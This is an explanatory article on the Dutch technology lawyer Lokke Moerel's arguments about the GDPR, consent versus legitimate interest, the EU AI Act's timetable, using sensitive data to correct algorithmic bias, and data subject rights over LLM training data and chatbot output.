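# Lokke Moerel on the EU AI Act, data protection and the governance of algorithms

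## Lokke Moerel's career and the European rules in question

Lokke Moerel (born 1965) is a Dutch technology lawyer, professor of global ICT law at Tilburg University and Senior Of Counsel at the American law firm Morrison Foerster, where she works from Amsterdam. She writes on the European Union's rules for personal data and artificial intelligence, and on who should be responsible for what companies and governments do with both. Her main claim is that the law should make organisations protect people. She argues that it currently relies on people to protect themselves through choices and rights they seldom use.

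Moerel made the claim most directly in *EU Data Protection Laws Are Not Fit For Purpose* (2020), an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). European law tries to protect people's autonomy by requiring organisations to tell them how they want to use their data and let them agree or refuse. Moerel thinks AI has broken this arrangement, because the processing is now so complex that only intricate privacy policies can describe it, and the average citizen cannot follow them. Organisations also design their consent screens so that people feel forced to click "OK" to reach the service. Moerel and the legal scholar Corien Prins call the outcome "mechanical proceduralism", in which an organisation follows the procedures for notice and consent without asking whether its use of the data is legitimate. Moerel wants society to decide where the red lines are and the law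 to hold organisations to them.

She took the argument further with Christine Lyon, then a partner at the same firm, in *Commoditization of Data is the Problem, Not the Solution*, a guest post for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). They compare unfair uses of data to misleading advertising. A company cannot justify misleading its customers by getting them to consent to it, and Moerel and Lyon see no reason to treat an unfair use of data differently. They add that companies exploit predictable weaknesses in how people choose (Google once tested 41 shades of blue to measure how users responded) and that people who must make choices everywhere have less attention for the ones that matter. An AI system that predicts people well enough can also steer the choice that consent should protect.

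The comparison works best for uses of data that hardly anyone would accept on reflection, and less well where people reasonably differ. If one patient gladly gives genetic data to a research project and another refuses, a single red line cannot accommodate both. Moerel and Lyon also point out that privacy violations stayed in the headlines after regulators gained the power to impose heavier fines. This is weak evidence, because the powers were then only about two years old and more enforcement produces more headlines. But the case against unreadable policies and manipulative screens does not depend on it, and other practitioners have reached the same conclusion. In *Yes, consent is dead*, another IAPP contributor argued that the law should regulate the organisations that control data and leave consent only a residual role.

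### Career and interests

Moerel worked at the Dutch law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek from 1989 to 2015, apart from two years at Linklaters in London, according to the CV on European Forum Alpbach's *Ph.D. Lokke MOEREL* page. She began in intellectual property, for clients including IBM, Philips and Intel, and in 1998 became the partner in charge of the firm's ICT department, according to her Tilburg University profile.

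Moerel has a doctorate from Tilburg, and in 2012 Oxford University Press published her book *Binding Corporate Rules*. Binding corporate rules are internal data protection rules that a multinational adopts for all its companies. Once regulators approve them, the multinational can send personal data from the EU to its own companies elsewhere. From 2004 Moerel led a working group of chief privacy officers at European multinationals that developed a set of these rules in consultation with the Dutch data protection authority. The company commits to the rules and the regulator checks that commitment, without customers or employees signing anything. Her later view of data protection as a whole is close to this approach.

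Moerel's Tilburg chair let her present that view before the present law existed. Her inaugural lecture in February 2014 was about how to make the draft EU data protection regulation "future proof". Weeks after the EU adopted the regulation, and two years before it applied, Moerel and Prins (2016) proposed a different framework for the private sector in *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis*.

Moerel moved to Morrison Foerster in January 2015. The firm's current profile, *Lokke Moerel*, gives her title as Senior Of Counsel, although the press sometimes calls her a partner. Since March 2015 she has also sat on the Cyber Security Council, which advises the Dutch cabinet. CIO Platform Netherlands' *Matthijs Zwart and Dennis Broeders Join the Cyber Security Council* (2026) announced the replacement of two members in August 2026. Moerel kept her seat, and the council's page lists her as a member for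 the academic sector. She also sits on the Monitoring Committee for the Dutch Corporate Governance Code, the body that oversees good-practice rules for listed companies. The Minister of Economic Affairs appointed her for four years from 17 March 2025, by a decree in the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2025).

She is also lead adviser to GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that the research organisation TNO is building with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The project has a starting budget of €13.5 million. In an interview for TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), Moerel argued that Europe cannot just write rules for technology that others build, because it would then always lag behind events and have nothing to bargain with. Her argument concerns digital autonomy, a state's ability to make its own decisions about the digital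 systems it depends on. Her role also gives her a practical stake in the law, since GPT-NL has to meet the European rules on training data that she criticises.

Moerel advises technology companies and also writes about the rules that apply to them. The IAPP's profile attributes her expertise in big data and AI to her work for large American technology companies on strategic privacy and ethical issues. According to TIAS's *Prof. Lokke Moerel*, she spends much of her time helping global companies respond to cyber incidents and to investigations by regulators in several countries. She also sits on the supervisory board of the Dutch Security TechFund, which, as Silicon Canals reported, invests in cybersecurity firms. Some of her proposals would help such clients by removing the need to obtain consent. Others would make more work for them, because she wants companies to justify uses of data that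 now require only a user's click. Her work for these clients is a reason to check her arguments closely, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person, including location traces and credit scores as well as names. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. A bank that decides to score loan applicants is a controller even if the scoring runs on another company's computers.

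Who counts as the controller can matter more than any other question. In 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority took the view that those who deploy chatbots based on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, are responsible for their prompts and the output. Moerel and her colleague Marijn Storm objected. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of their article (2024), if that reasoning makes consumers controllers, every responsibility under the GDPR passes to the individual. A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, regards such a transfer as a breach of the GDPR's principle of fairness. On this point, Moerel's main claim works against the companies that supply chatbots.

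A controller needs a legal ground for every use of personal data. The GDPR offers six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. For a private company that wants to use data for AI, consent and legitimate interest matter most.

Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people may withdraw it at any time. The EU's highest court has had to rule that a pre-ticked box does not amount to consent. The EDPB has had to clarify that a "cookie wall", which shuts visitors out of a website until they accept tracking, does not give them a free choice. Moerel cites both as signs of a system focused too much on formalities.

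Legitimate interest allows a controller to act without consent if it passes a test in three parts:

1. The controller, or a third party, has a real and lawful interest, such as preventing payment fraud.
2. The use is necessary for that interest, so that no less intrusive means would serve equally well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

Safeguards count in the third step, so a company that strips out names and deletes records after a month has a better case than one that keeps everything. Moerel therefore holds that legitimate interest can protect people better than consent, which involves no such weighing. However, the controller carries out the test itself. It must be able to justify the result to the data protection authority, but the authority usually checks only afterwards, if at all. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations critical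 of looser rules, still accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis "when the three-step test is correctly applied".

Moerel overstates the role of consent when she speaks of "a legal system based on consent". Consent is only one of the six grounds, and whichever ground applies, the controller must keep data secure, collect no more than necessary and account for its use. Her criticism fits everyday practice online, where people encounter consent screens, better than it fits the text of the law.

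Under purpose limitation, a controller that has a ground for collecting data still may not use it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A hospital that takes scans to treat patients, for example, cannot simply pass them to an insurer to set premiums. The rule is especially restrictive for AI because developers often train models on data collected for other purposes. Moerel and Prins would replace purpose limitation with a single test of legitimate interest that applies from the data's collection to its destruction.

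The GDPR has stricter rules for special-category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. It forbids their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not an exception. A company with an excellent reason to use health data and strong safeguards may still have no lawful way to use it. Moerel objects to a fixed list of special categories because the same data can be sensitive in one context and harmless in another.

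People also have data subject rights, including the rights to access, correct and delete their data and to object to its processing. Article 22 adds protection against significant decisions that a machine takes without meaningful human involvement. To fulfil these rights, the controller must be able to find the person's data. This is easy with a customer file, but experts disagree about whether an LLM contains personal data at all. The Hamburg DPA (2024) concluded that LLMs store no personal data, so people can exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that most LLMs memorise some of their training data and can reproduce it, so some models are themselves personal data and data subject rights apply to them.

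The training data raise a separate problem. *Why data subjects' rights to LLM training data are not relevant*, a later article in the same series as Moerel and Storm's piece, describes it as a conundrum. Regulators want developers to honour people's rights throughout training and also to anonymise the training data, but a developer that has anonymised the data properly can no longer tell whose data to hand over or delete.

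### The AI Act and its timetable

Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, traces the GDPR to fundamental rights and the AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, to product safety. Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system must meet requirements that increase with the risk before putting it on the market, much as the maker of a lift must show that it is safe before selling it.

The Act bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. High-risk systems are lawful, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use such systems, which the Act calls deployers, have lighter duties. High-risk systems include stand-alone systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III of the Act), and systems that form part of products already covered by EU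 safety law, such as toys and lifts (Annex I). Transparency rules apply to chatbots and to synthetic images, sound and text. Providers of general-purpose models, including LLMs, have separate duties. Most other AI systems face few new obligations.

The GDPR still applies alongside these rules. As a controller, the bank in the earlier example needs a legal ground for using applicants' data and must respond when applicants exercise their rights. Under the AI Act, the company that built the scoring system must show that it has tested and documented the system, and the bank must have competent people oversee it. Complying with one law doesn't guarantee compliance with the other, since a well-tested system can still rely on data that nobody was entitled to use.

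Because the two laws overlap, some organisations must carry out two assessments. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. The EDPB and the European Commission have been preparing joint guidelines. Roccia reported in June 2026 that these might let organisations cover both assessments in one document. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, added that organisations that need the fundamental rights assessment will most likely also need the data protection assessment, but that those that need the data protection assessment do not always need the fundamental rights one.

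The AI Act applies in stages, and the EU has already changed the schedule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One part amends the AI Act, and another amends the GDPR and other data laws. The AI Act part has been in force since 27 July 2026. The dates below come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the amendment.

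| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy rules and the original prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply; EU governance bodies must be in place |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules apply; enforcement starts for the rules then in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material apply; transitional period ends for certain older systems that generate synthetic content |
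| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment, in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (Annex I) |

The amendment delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026. It delayed those for AI in products by a year, from 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It also allowed wider use of special-category data to detect and correct bias, which bears directly on Moerel's criticism of the fixed list.

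The delay makes people depend on the GDPR more than legislators had planned. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the assessment of people's creditworthiness as an example of a high-risk use. If such a system turns someone down in December 2026, that person cannot yet invoke the AI Act's high-risk rules and must rely on the GDPR and ordinary consumer and equality law. The other half of the Digital Omnibus, still pending in June 2026 according to the IAPP, would amend the GDPR to say that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI. In February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had agreed that developers may do so but saw no need for the new provision.

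## Deciding when personal data may be used

Moerel proposed an alternative to consent in *Big Data Protection*, her 2014 inaugural lecture. The draft GDPR gave people stronger rights to information and consent so that they could make better choices. Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, reported her objection that this would obstruct companies that collect data on their own initiative, analyse them and only then see whether a new service is possible. Such a company can't tell people what it will use their data for when it asks for consent, because it doesn't know yet. Moerel favoured a more American, "harm-based" approach, in which a company would have to ask for consent only if its use of the data harmed people.

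A company that doesn't know what it will do with the data can't know whether it will do harm. Two years later, *Privacy voor de homo digitalis* (Moerel and Prins 2016), the full Dutch text of their proposal, kept the lecture's idea that legitimate interest should be the central test. Moerel and Prins rejected a system, popular in the United States, that allows unrestricted data collection and regulates only misuse. They saw much merit in it, but feared that companies and governments would tap telecom networks and hoard whatever they found in case it became useful.

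### Why the old tests lose their grip

Moerel and Prins think purpose limitation worked as long as data were a by-product of a service. A travel agency needs a name, a date of birth and an account number to book a flight, but it does not need the traveller's religion, so it may not ask for it. An insurer that puts tracking boxes in cars gathers driving data first, then looks for correlations and designs policies around them. Its purpose is to exploit the data, so almost any data will serve that purpose. The insurer also chooses the purpose itself and profits from the choice. Moerel and Prins had made the same point about web shops in 2015, in *On the Death of Purpose Limitation*. A shop can give visitors access to its site without tracking them, but it needs the tracking if its purpose is to learn how they behave.

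This may be a failure of enforcement more than of the principle. The GDPR, as quoted in PANELFIT, requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and a regulator could reject "developing new products" as too vague. An insurer could also describe its interest as vaguely as its purpose, so if the new test is stricter, that must be because of the weighing that follows.

Moerel and Prins call the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide what happens to their own data, an illusion. They cite a World Economic Forum estimate that an average person would need about 250 working hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. In a 2015 Dutch survey, half the respondents did not read privacy terms at all, and more than half of those found them too long. Shorter texts don't solve this. Moerel and Prins quote the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops,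 who observed that the simpler a consent procedure is, the less people understand what they are agreeing to. They would instead require companies to build privacy protection into their systems from the start. They would also have infrastructure suppliers share that duty where appropriate, because these suppliers have no interest of their own in evading the rules.

They regard data quality as relative too. A rule that data must be accurate is easy to apply to an address. But large-scale analysis produces probabilities, which can be wrong about a particular person even when every input is correct. For example, a careful driver whose data resemble those of careless drivers can't fix the prediction by having the file corrected.

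### One test from collection to deletion

Moerel and Prins would have a company justify the interest it serves, at every stage in the life of the data. This would replace several separate tests with one:

| What the controller must show now | What it would have to show instead |
|---|---|
| It specified a lawful purpose before collecting the data | It specified a lawful and real interest before collecting the data |
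| It collects no more than the purpose requires | It collects no more than the interest requires |
| It has one of the six legal grounds | It has a legitimate interest; consent and contract only count in the weighing |
| Any later use is compatible with the original purpose | The later use passes the same legitimate-interest test |

For the insurer, this would mean naming an interest, such as pricing policies by driving behaviour, before it fitted any boxes. It would have to show that less data, such as mileage and braking without locations, would not be enough. It would then have to weigh its interest against what a record of someone's journeys reveals about them. If it later wanted to sell the data to a car maker, it would have to repeat all these steps. It could not keep the data once the interest no longer justified it.

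Moerel and Prins draw largely on a 2014 opinion of the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of European regulators that preceded the EDPB, for the factors to weigh. The controller's case is stronger if its interest is also a public one, and weaker if the data are sensitive, if the controller combines them with other data on a large scale, or if people would not reasonably expect the use. The balance of power also matters, so an employer has less freedom than a shop, and children deserve more protection than adults. Safeguards such as encryption or an unconditional opt-out can strengthen the controller's case.

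The controller would have to record the interest, the weighing and the safeguards, and preferably publish them, so that customers, regulators and courts could check the result. Moerel and Prins deny that this amounts to deregulation, because a company that could collect only what a legitimate interest requires might end up with less data than now, or with none.

### Two flu apps

In *Purpose or Interest*, a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, Moerel uses two imaginary phone apps to show how the tests can give different results. One is an ordinary app that tracks its users' movements and calls, predicts whether they are likely to catch flu and tells them which friends to avoid, even friends who are not yet ill. The other is a similar app that the World Health Organization (WHO) uses to protect the public during a pandemic. Both apps need the same data for the same purpose, which is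 to monitor and predict illness, so anyone who considers only the purpose and the data it requires has to treat them alike.

The interest test gives different results for the two apps. The seller of the commercial app wants income, and its users want to avoid a week in bed. These interests are weighed against those of the users' friends, whose health the app predicts although they may never have installed it. The WHO wants to prevent deaths, which can justify a greater intrusion. Moerel and Prins add that people would probably welcome the WHO's app even if a commercial contractor ran it, so the interest matters rather than the kind of organisation.

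The example depends on describing the purpose very broadly. If the company has to state its purpose as "selling flu warnings" and the WHO as "containing an epidemic", their purposes differ as well. Purpose is also only one of the factors that matter under European law. A public health authority could rely on its public task, while the company would probably need explicit consent, because predictions of illness are health data. Moerel and Prins limit their proposal to the private sector, so a public body's own app falls outside it. Two private apps, such as one from a medical charity and one from an insurer, would make a better comparison.

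A good cause also counts in the controller's favour each time it wants to reuse the data. People who share data about their movements during an epidemic may not want it used for another project, and purpose limitation protects them even when that project is worthy.

### What the GDPR adopted

In 2015 the EU came close to adopting part of the idea. The European Commission had proposed letting a controller reuse data for an incompatible purpose if it had a new legal ground other than legitimate interest. In June the Council, which represents the national governments, added legitimate interest. Moerel and Prins defended the Council's approach as the only feasible way to guarantee protection. The Working Party and about 65 non-governmental organisations objected that it would make purpose limitation meaningless, and the legislators dropped it. By then Moerel and Prins also had doubts about the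 drafting. Because the Council would have added a fifth test to the existing four, they wondered why it wanted to keep the compatibility test at all.

The GDPR therefore kept purpose limitation and all six legal grounds. Kamara and De Hert (2018) explain in *Understanding the Balancing Act Behind the Legitimate Interest of the Controller Ground* that these grounds are largely the same as those in the 1995 directive. Article 6(4) now lists factors for deciding whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, including the link between the two purposes, the context, the possible consequences and the safeguards. Moerel and Prins thought this gave companies somewhat more room, because the legislators had moved people's "reasonable expectations" from the article to the recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the law.

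The Court of Justice of the EU has since moved slightly in their direction. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), it held that a judge in a civil case may order a building company to hand over a staff register kept for tax inspections, after weighing the interests of the workers listed in it. *Quo Vadis Purpose Limitation*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that the current wording of EU law raises questions about what purpose the compatibility rule still serves.

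Abolishing the principle of purpose limitation altogether would be much harder. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires organisations to use personal data for specified purposes, and it names consent as a legal basis. Kamara and De Hert point out that ordinary EU legislation cannot go beyond the Charter's limits. A regulation that removed both purpose limitation and consent as independent requirements would be open to challenge on this ground.

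In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by contrast, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose extending purpose limitation to AI models themselves, to make their developers accountable and prevent collective harm. Their proposal exposes a gap in the interest test, because the insurer weighs its interest only against those of the drivers whose data it holds, but can apply the resulting model to drivers who never had a box in their car.

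### When a company judges its own interest

Critics objected that the single test was too vague and that companies would apply it themselves. Moerel and Prins replied that companies already choose their own purpose and legal ground, that regulators already check mostly afterwards, and that courts clarify open standards over time, as they did with misleading advertising. This shows only that the proposal would be no worse than current law in these respects.

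Other critics considered purpose limitation stricter than the legitimate interest test because a controller must specify a lawful purpose in advance. Moerel and Prins answered that a legitimate interest must also be lawful and specified in advance. They compared the regulators' criteria for the various tests to show that legitimate interest covers them all. However, regulators judging compatibility also look at how the new purpose relates to the original one, and no criterion for legitimate interest directly corresponds to this. People's reasonable expectations cover part of it, but a company can change those expectations by announcing new uses often enough.

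Meta's personalised advertising is a useful test, because the company has defended much the same practice on several legal grounds. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Meta treated the advertising as part of its contract with users. The Irish regulator rejected this in January 2023 and fined the company €390 million. Meta then switched to legitimate interest, which means it had applied the balancing test and decided in its own favour. In July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court accepted that personalised advertising can be a legitimate interest. But it held that users' interests prevail, because people who use a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data for advertising without their consent.

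Moerel and Prins had rightly warned years earlier that companies used contract as a ground for processing that would fail a proper weighing of interests. But no one weighed those interests properly until a court did, five years after the GDPR began to apply.

The second major ruling concerned a Dutch case. The KNLTB, the Dutch tennis association, had sold members' details to two sponsors, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €525,000. The authority held that a purely commercial interest could never be legitimate. *The Dutch Data Protection Authority explains the “legitimate interests” ground*, a commentary by the law firm AKD, contrasted this view with that of the British regulator, which accepts commercial interests. In October 2024 the Court disagreed with the Dutch authority, ruling that any lawful interest can count, including a commercial one. The association still had to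 show that it needed to share the data without asking its members, and the Court observed that the association could have informed them beforehand and asked whether they agreed. The Court left the final decision to the court in Amsterdam.

In both cases the Court applied the legitimate-interest test and came back to consent. Moerel and Prins also leave room for consent, but only in addition to a justification. A company would need good reasons and, for intrusive uses, permission as well. That is stricter than current law, under which valid consent can be enough on its own. They do not fully settle how much permission should count. If an opt-in can make a doubtful use acceptable, companies will go back to designing screens that people click away, but if it can't, some people will be unable to agree to things they want.

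Kamara and De Hert argue that legitimate interest is not a loophole if controllers apply it in good faith, because authorities and courts can review the outcome. They also mention the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection to balancing in general, that without rational standards people weigh interests arbitrarily or out of habit. The two rulings supply some standards, but only for disputes that reached a court. The GDPR requires a company to tell people which interest it pursues, but not to publish how it weighed that interest against theirs. Without publication or regular inspection, people's protection depends on how much the company wants to protect them, and the test may protect them even less than unreadable consent screens do.

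### Putting a price on personal data

After the 2023 ruling, Meta began relying on consent. From November 2023, its European users could either accept personalised advertising or pay €9.99 a month on the web to use Facebook and Instagram without ads. In June 2020, Moerel and Lyon had examined the opposite arrangement, in which companies pay people for their data, but many of their objections also apply to Meta's.

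They were responding to American proposals. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had suggested a "data dividend" that would give residents a share of the wealth technology companies make from their data. Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl proposed data unions, which would negotiate payment for data as trade unions negotiate wages.

There is a serious case for such schemes. Companies already earn money from personal data, and refusing to price the data lets them keep all that money. A price also gives a company a reason to collect less. And a union could employ people to read the terms and bargain over them, which individuals can't realistically do.

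Moerel and Lyon don't object to redistribution, but they want governments to treat it as economic policy, separate from privacy law. One problem is the lack of an agreed method for valuing data. The value of data to a company is also a poor guide to the harm their loss would do to the person. An email address is hardly sensitive, but with a password it can be used to open someone's other accounts. Someone may refuse to sell a fact about their private life at any price, even if it is worth very little to a company.

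They also expect individual bargaining to turn privacy into a luxury good, because people who need the money will feel more pressure to sell. That pressure makes their consent less free. A buyer who has paid for data will also expect to keep them even if the seller withdraws consent, and stronger legal protection for the buyer would leave the seller with less control over the data after the sale.

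Moerel and Lyon's argument is weaker against data unions. They object that people would have to start paying for email and social media, and might gain or lose money overall. But a union could in principle negotiate limits on how data is used as well as fees. Poorer people also already give up their data when they cannot afford a service that leaves them alone. In *The Problem with Treating Data as a Commodity*, Schneier quotes a Brookings paper that objects to any form of data ownership on different grounds: people keep an interest in information about themselves even after they have "sold" it, and society needs information to circulate.

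"Consent or pay" reverses the direction of payment but puts the same pressure on people with little money. The Court left some room for it in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, saying that users who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In April 2024 the EDPB took a stricter line, concluding that large online platforms in most cases do not obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between paying and accepting behavioural advertising. It advised them to consider also offering a free option with advertising that uses little or no personal data.

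The European Commission reached a similar result through the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million because the company had not offered users an equivalent service that used less of their data. Meta then committed to letting EU users choose less personalised advertising from January 2026. The EDPB's opinion covers only large platforms, so it doesn't settle whether a newspaper may ask readers to accept tracking or subscribe.

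## Using sensitive data to train AI models and correct bias

Developers who want to avoid discrimination often delete ethnicity, sex and religion from the data before they train a model, assuming that an algorithm can't discriminate by a characteristic missing from its data. In an opinion piece that made the IAPP's *Top 10 Privacy Perspectives of 2018* (2018), Moerel argued that this doesn't work. Morrison & Foerster's summary of the piece uses crime prediction as its example. Police stopped and searched more people from ethnic minorities, so the records show more convictions among them, and a model trained on those records gives them higher risk scores. The bias comes from the historical data, not from an error in the algorithm. Moerel concluded that developers can expose and correct such bias only if they know who belongs to a vulnerable group, and she wanted to break the taboo on collecting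 that information.

### Why deleting the label leaves the bias

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 5% of each group, or 50 people, commit an offence. Police stop 10% of group A and 30% of group B at random. They find 5 offenders among the 100 people stopped in A and 15 among the 300 stopped in B, so they record three times as many offenders in B even though both groups offend at the same rate.

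Now the developer deletes the group label but keeps the postcode. Suppose that 80% of group A live in the north of the city and 80% of group B in the south. The north then has 7 recorded offenders per 1,000 residents and the south has 13. A model that learns from these records will give residents of the south higher risk scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual offenders | 5% | 5% |
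| Recorded offenders | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Average risk score if the model uses only postcode | 0.82% | 1.18% |

Members of B still score 44% higher on average than members of A, because the postcode has become a proxy for the group. Calculating the last row of the table requires knowing who belongs to which group. A developer without that information sees only that the south scores higher than the north, which might be accurate.

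Group labels also help to find the cause of the difference in the records. Police found an offender in 5% of their stops in both groups, which suggests that the difference comes from the number of stops. But this check also requires the number of stops, and it is this simple only because the stops are random. If officers choose whom to stop, equal success rates don't prove that the groups offend at equal rates. Moerel is right that developers need the labels, but they can't work out from the labels alone how to correct the data.

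The distortion can grow if police act on the scores. A force that sends more patrols to the south will record more offenders there, and the next model will be trained on those records. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) built and tested its own predictive policing models. FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) warns that algorithms can develop bias over time and send police to the wrong parts of a city.

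### When developers may collect the labels

The GDPR lists ethnicity, but not sex, as a special category of data. A company can therefore often record sex on ordinary legal grounds, but a lender that wanted to test its scoring system for ethnic bias had little to rely on except its customers' explicit consent.

In line with Moerel's basic point, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and its reuse, keep it from other parties, document why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

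The 2026 amendment widened this permission. The Commission had proposed extending it to other AI systems and models and to the organisations that deploy them, and replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted to keep the stricter wording, and the Council took the same position in March 2026. The wording matters to a company that could get a rough answer from anonymised statistics and a more precise one from its customers' files.

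Critics object that collecting sensitive data to test for bias creates new risks. A company that asks its customers for their ethnicity creates a file that can leak, or that a later management or government can use to discriminate. Some customers will refuse to answer, which can skew the test. Deleting the data promptly limits the danger, but if bias can return, the company has to collect the data again for each new test. An independent body could hold the data and test the company's scores, although it would need its own legal basis. These objections are good reasons to control the data tightly, but companies still need it, because without it they cannot show that their systems treat different groups alike.

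### From search results to chatbot answers

Developers collect sensitive data for bias tests on purpose, but when they scrape the web to train an LLM, they also collect information about people's illnesses, beliefs and criminal records incidentally. In May 2024 the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce accepted that developers might rely on legitimate interest for scraping, but it wanted them to filter out special-category data before training. The Dutch authority considered scraping almost always unlawful.

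Later that year, Moerel and Storm argued in *Using special categories of data for training LLMs* that a strict ban on special-category data would amount to a ban on LLMs. To answer questions about politicians and religious leaders, a model has to learn from text that reveals their opinions and beliefs, and they often did not publish that text themselves. News sites may publish it under an exemption for journalism, but LLM developers cannot use that exemption.

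Moerel and Storm found a way out in *GC and Others v CNIL*, a 2019 ruling of the EU Court on search engines. The people who brought the case wanted the ban on special-category data to apply to the search engine in full. The search engine replied that it merely linked to what others had published. The Court accepted neither position and reasoned as follows:

1. A search engine is not responsible for the sensitive data on someone else's page. It is responsible for showing a link to that page when a user searches for a person's name.
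2. The ban therefore applies to the search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".
3. It does not have to check every page in advance, which the Court's advocate general had called "neither possible nor desirable".
4. When someone asks it to remove a link, it must check whether an exception allows it to keep the link. The public's freedom of information can provide one.

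Moerel and Storm apply this reasoning to LLMs. The developer did not put the sensitive data online, but its chatbot may reveal them in an answer. They therefore argue that the ban should apply to the answer, and that the developer should check it when the person concerned asks, then either block it or identify an exception to the ban. They still expect developers to use reputable sources and to filter out data such as passport details and credit card numbers.

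Moerel and Storm also think the distinction between ordinary and special-category data matters less here than the distinction between public and non-public people. Public figures must accept reports on many aspects of their lives, sometimes including their health. For everyone else, they doubt that a developer has a legitimate interest in letting a chatbot reveal any personal data at all.

### What a request can achieve

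In her 2025 article for the IAPP on rights over training data, Moerel argued that developers should anonymise the data of non-public persons before training but may keep the data of public persons. Anonymising text takes more than deleting names, because a model needs names to learn how sentences work. For example, if a sentence says that James checked a car and found that the oil needed changing, the model has to learn that the oil belongs to the car and not to James. Developers therefore need methods that hide who James is but leave the sentence intact.

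Moerel thinks people gain little from rights over the training data. Deleting a text from the dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it, and retraining a large model takes months. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, suggested that people could submit a copy of a document for the developer to search for. Moerel replied that the developer has usually broken up and cleaned the text by then, so a failed search does not show that the document wasn't used.

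Suppose a head of state asks a developer to remove every reference to his cancer. On Moerel's approach, the developer can leave the training data alone, since the reports are already public and he can object to the publishers, but it must look at the chatbot's answers. If his office announced the diagnosis, he has made it public himself, which is one of the GDPR's exceptions. If a newspaper revealed it against his wishes, the developer must argue that the public has a substantial interest in knowing. The developer might keep the diagnosis and block details of his treatment that have no bearing on his public role.

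A private individual named John Smith, for example, described his depression on a forum under his own name and now asks the developer to delete the post from its training data. If the developer anonymised the data properly, it cannot find him, and the GDPR does not require it to keep extra information just to identify him. If the anonymisation missed his post, deleting it won't alter the existing model. Moerel would instead have him ask the developer to block the chatbot's answers about his depression. But he first has to discover that the chatbot gives such answers, and the developer has to distinguish him from other John Smiths. A filter on the name would block answers about all of them. For a narrower filter, the developer would have to keep a record of which John Smith it is protecting, and perhaps of what he wants to hide.

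Requests about a model's answers depend on people's own initiative, which Moerel elsewhere considers a poor form of protection. A head of state has staff to make these requests, while John Smith depends almost entirely on what the developer did before training. But Moerel is too dismissive of deletion. Developers regularly train new models, and deletion can keep his post out of the next one.

### How far the comparison with search engines holds

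A search engine can remove a link from its results immediately, but an LLM may have memorised the text of the linked page. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* reports that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise more of a text the more often it appears in the training data. In some settings, attackers can extract large amounts of that data. How much information a model holds about someone depends on how famous they are, but the paper adds that it probably holds some about anyone whose information was on a website.

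The International Center for Law & Economics' *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026) stresses that a model contains probabilities for sequences of words, not records that anyone could look up. This description is fair, but patients will hardly care about the format if a prompt can retrieve their diagnosis. In *Do LLMs 'store' personal data?*, Moerel and Storm (2024) call storage the wrong question, which fits their focus on chatbot output.

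In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB also considered whether AI models can reveal personal data, and concluded that the answer depends on the model. A developer may treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them through prompts, is insignificant. This test covers attackers as well as ordinary users, and the model as well as the chatbot built on it. Output filters protect only the chatbot, because anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run the model without the filters.

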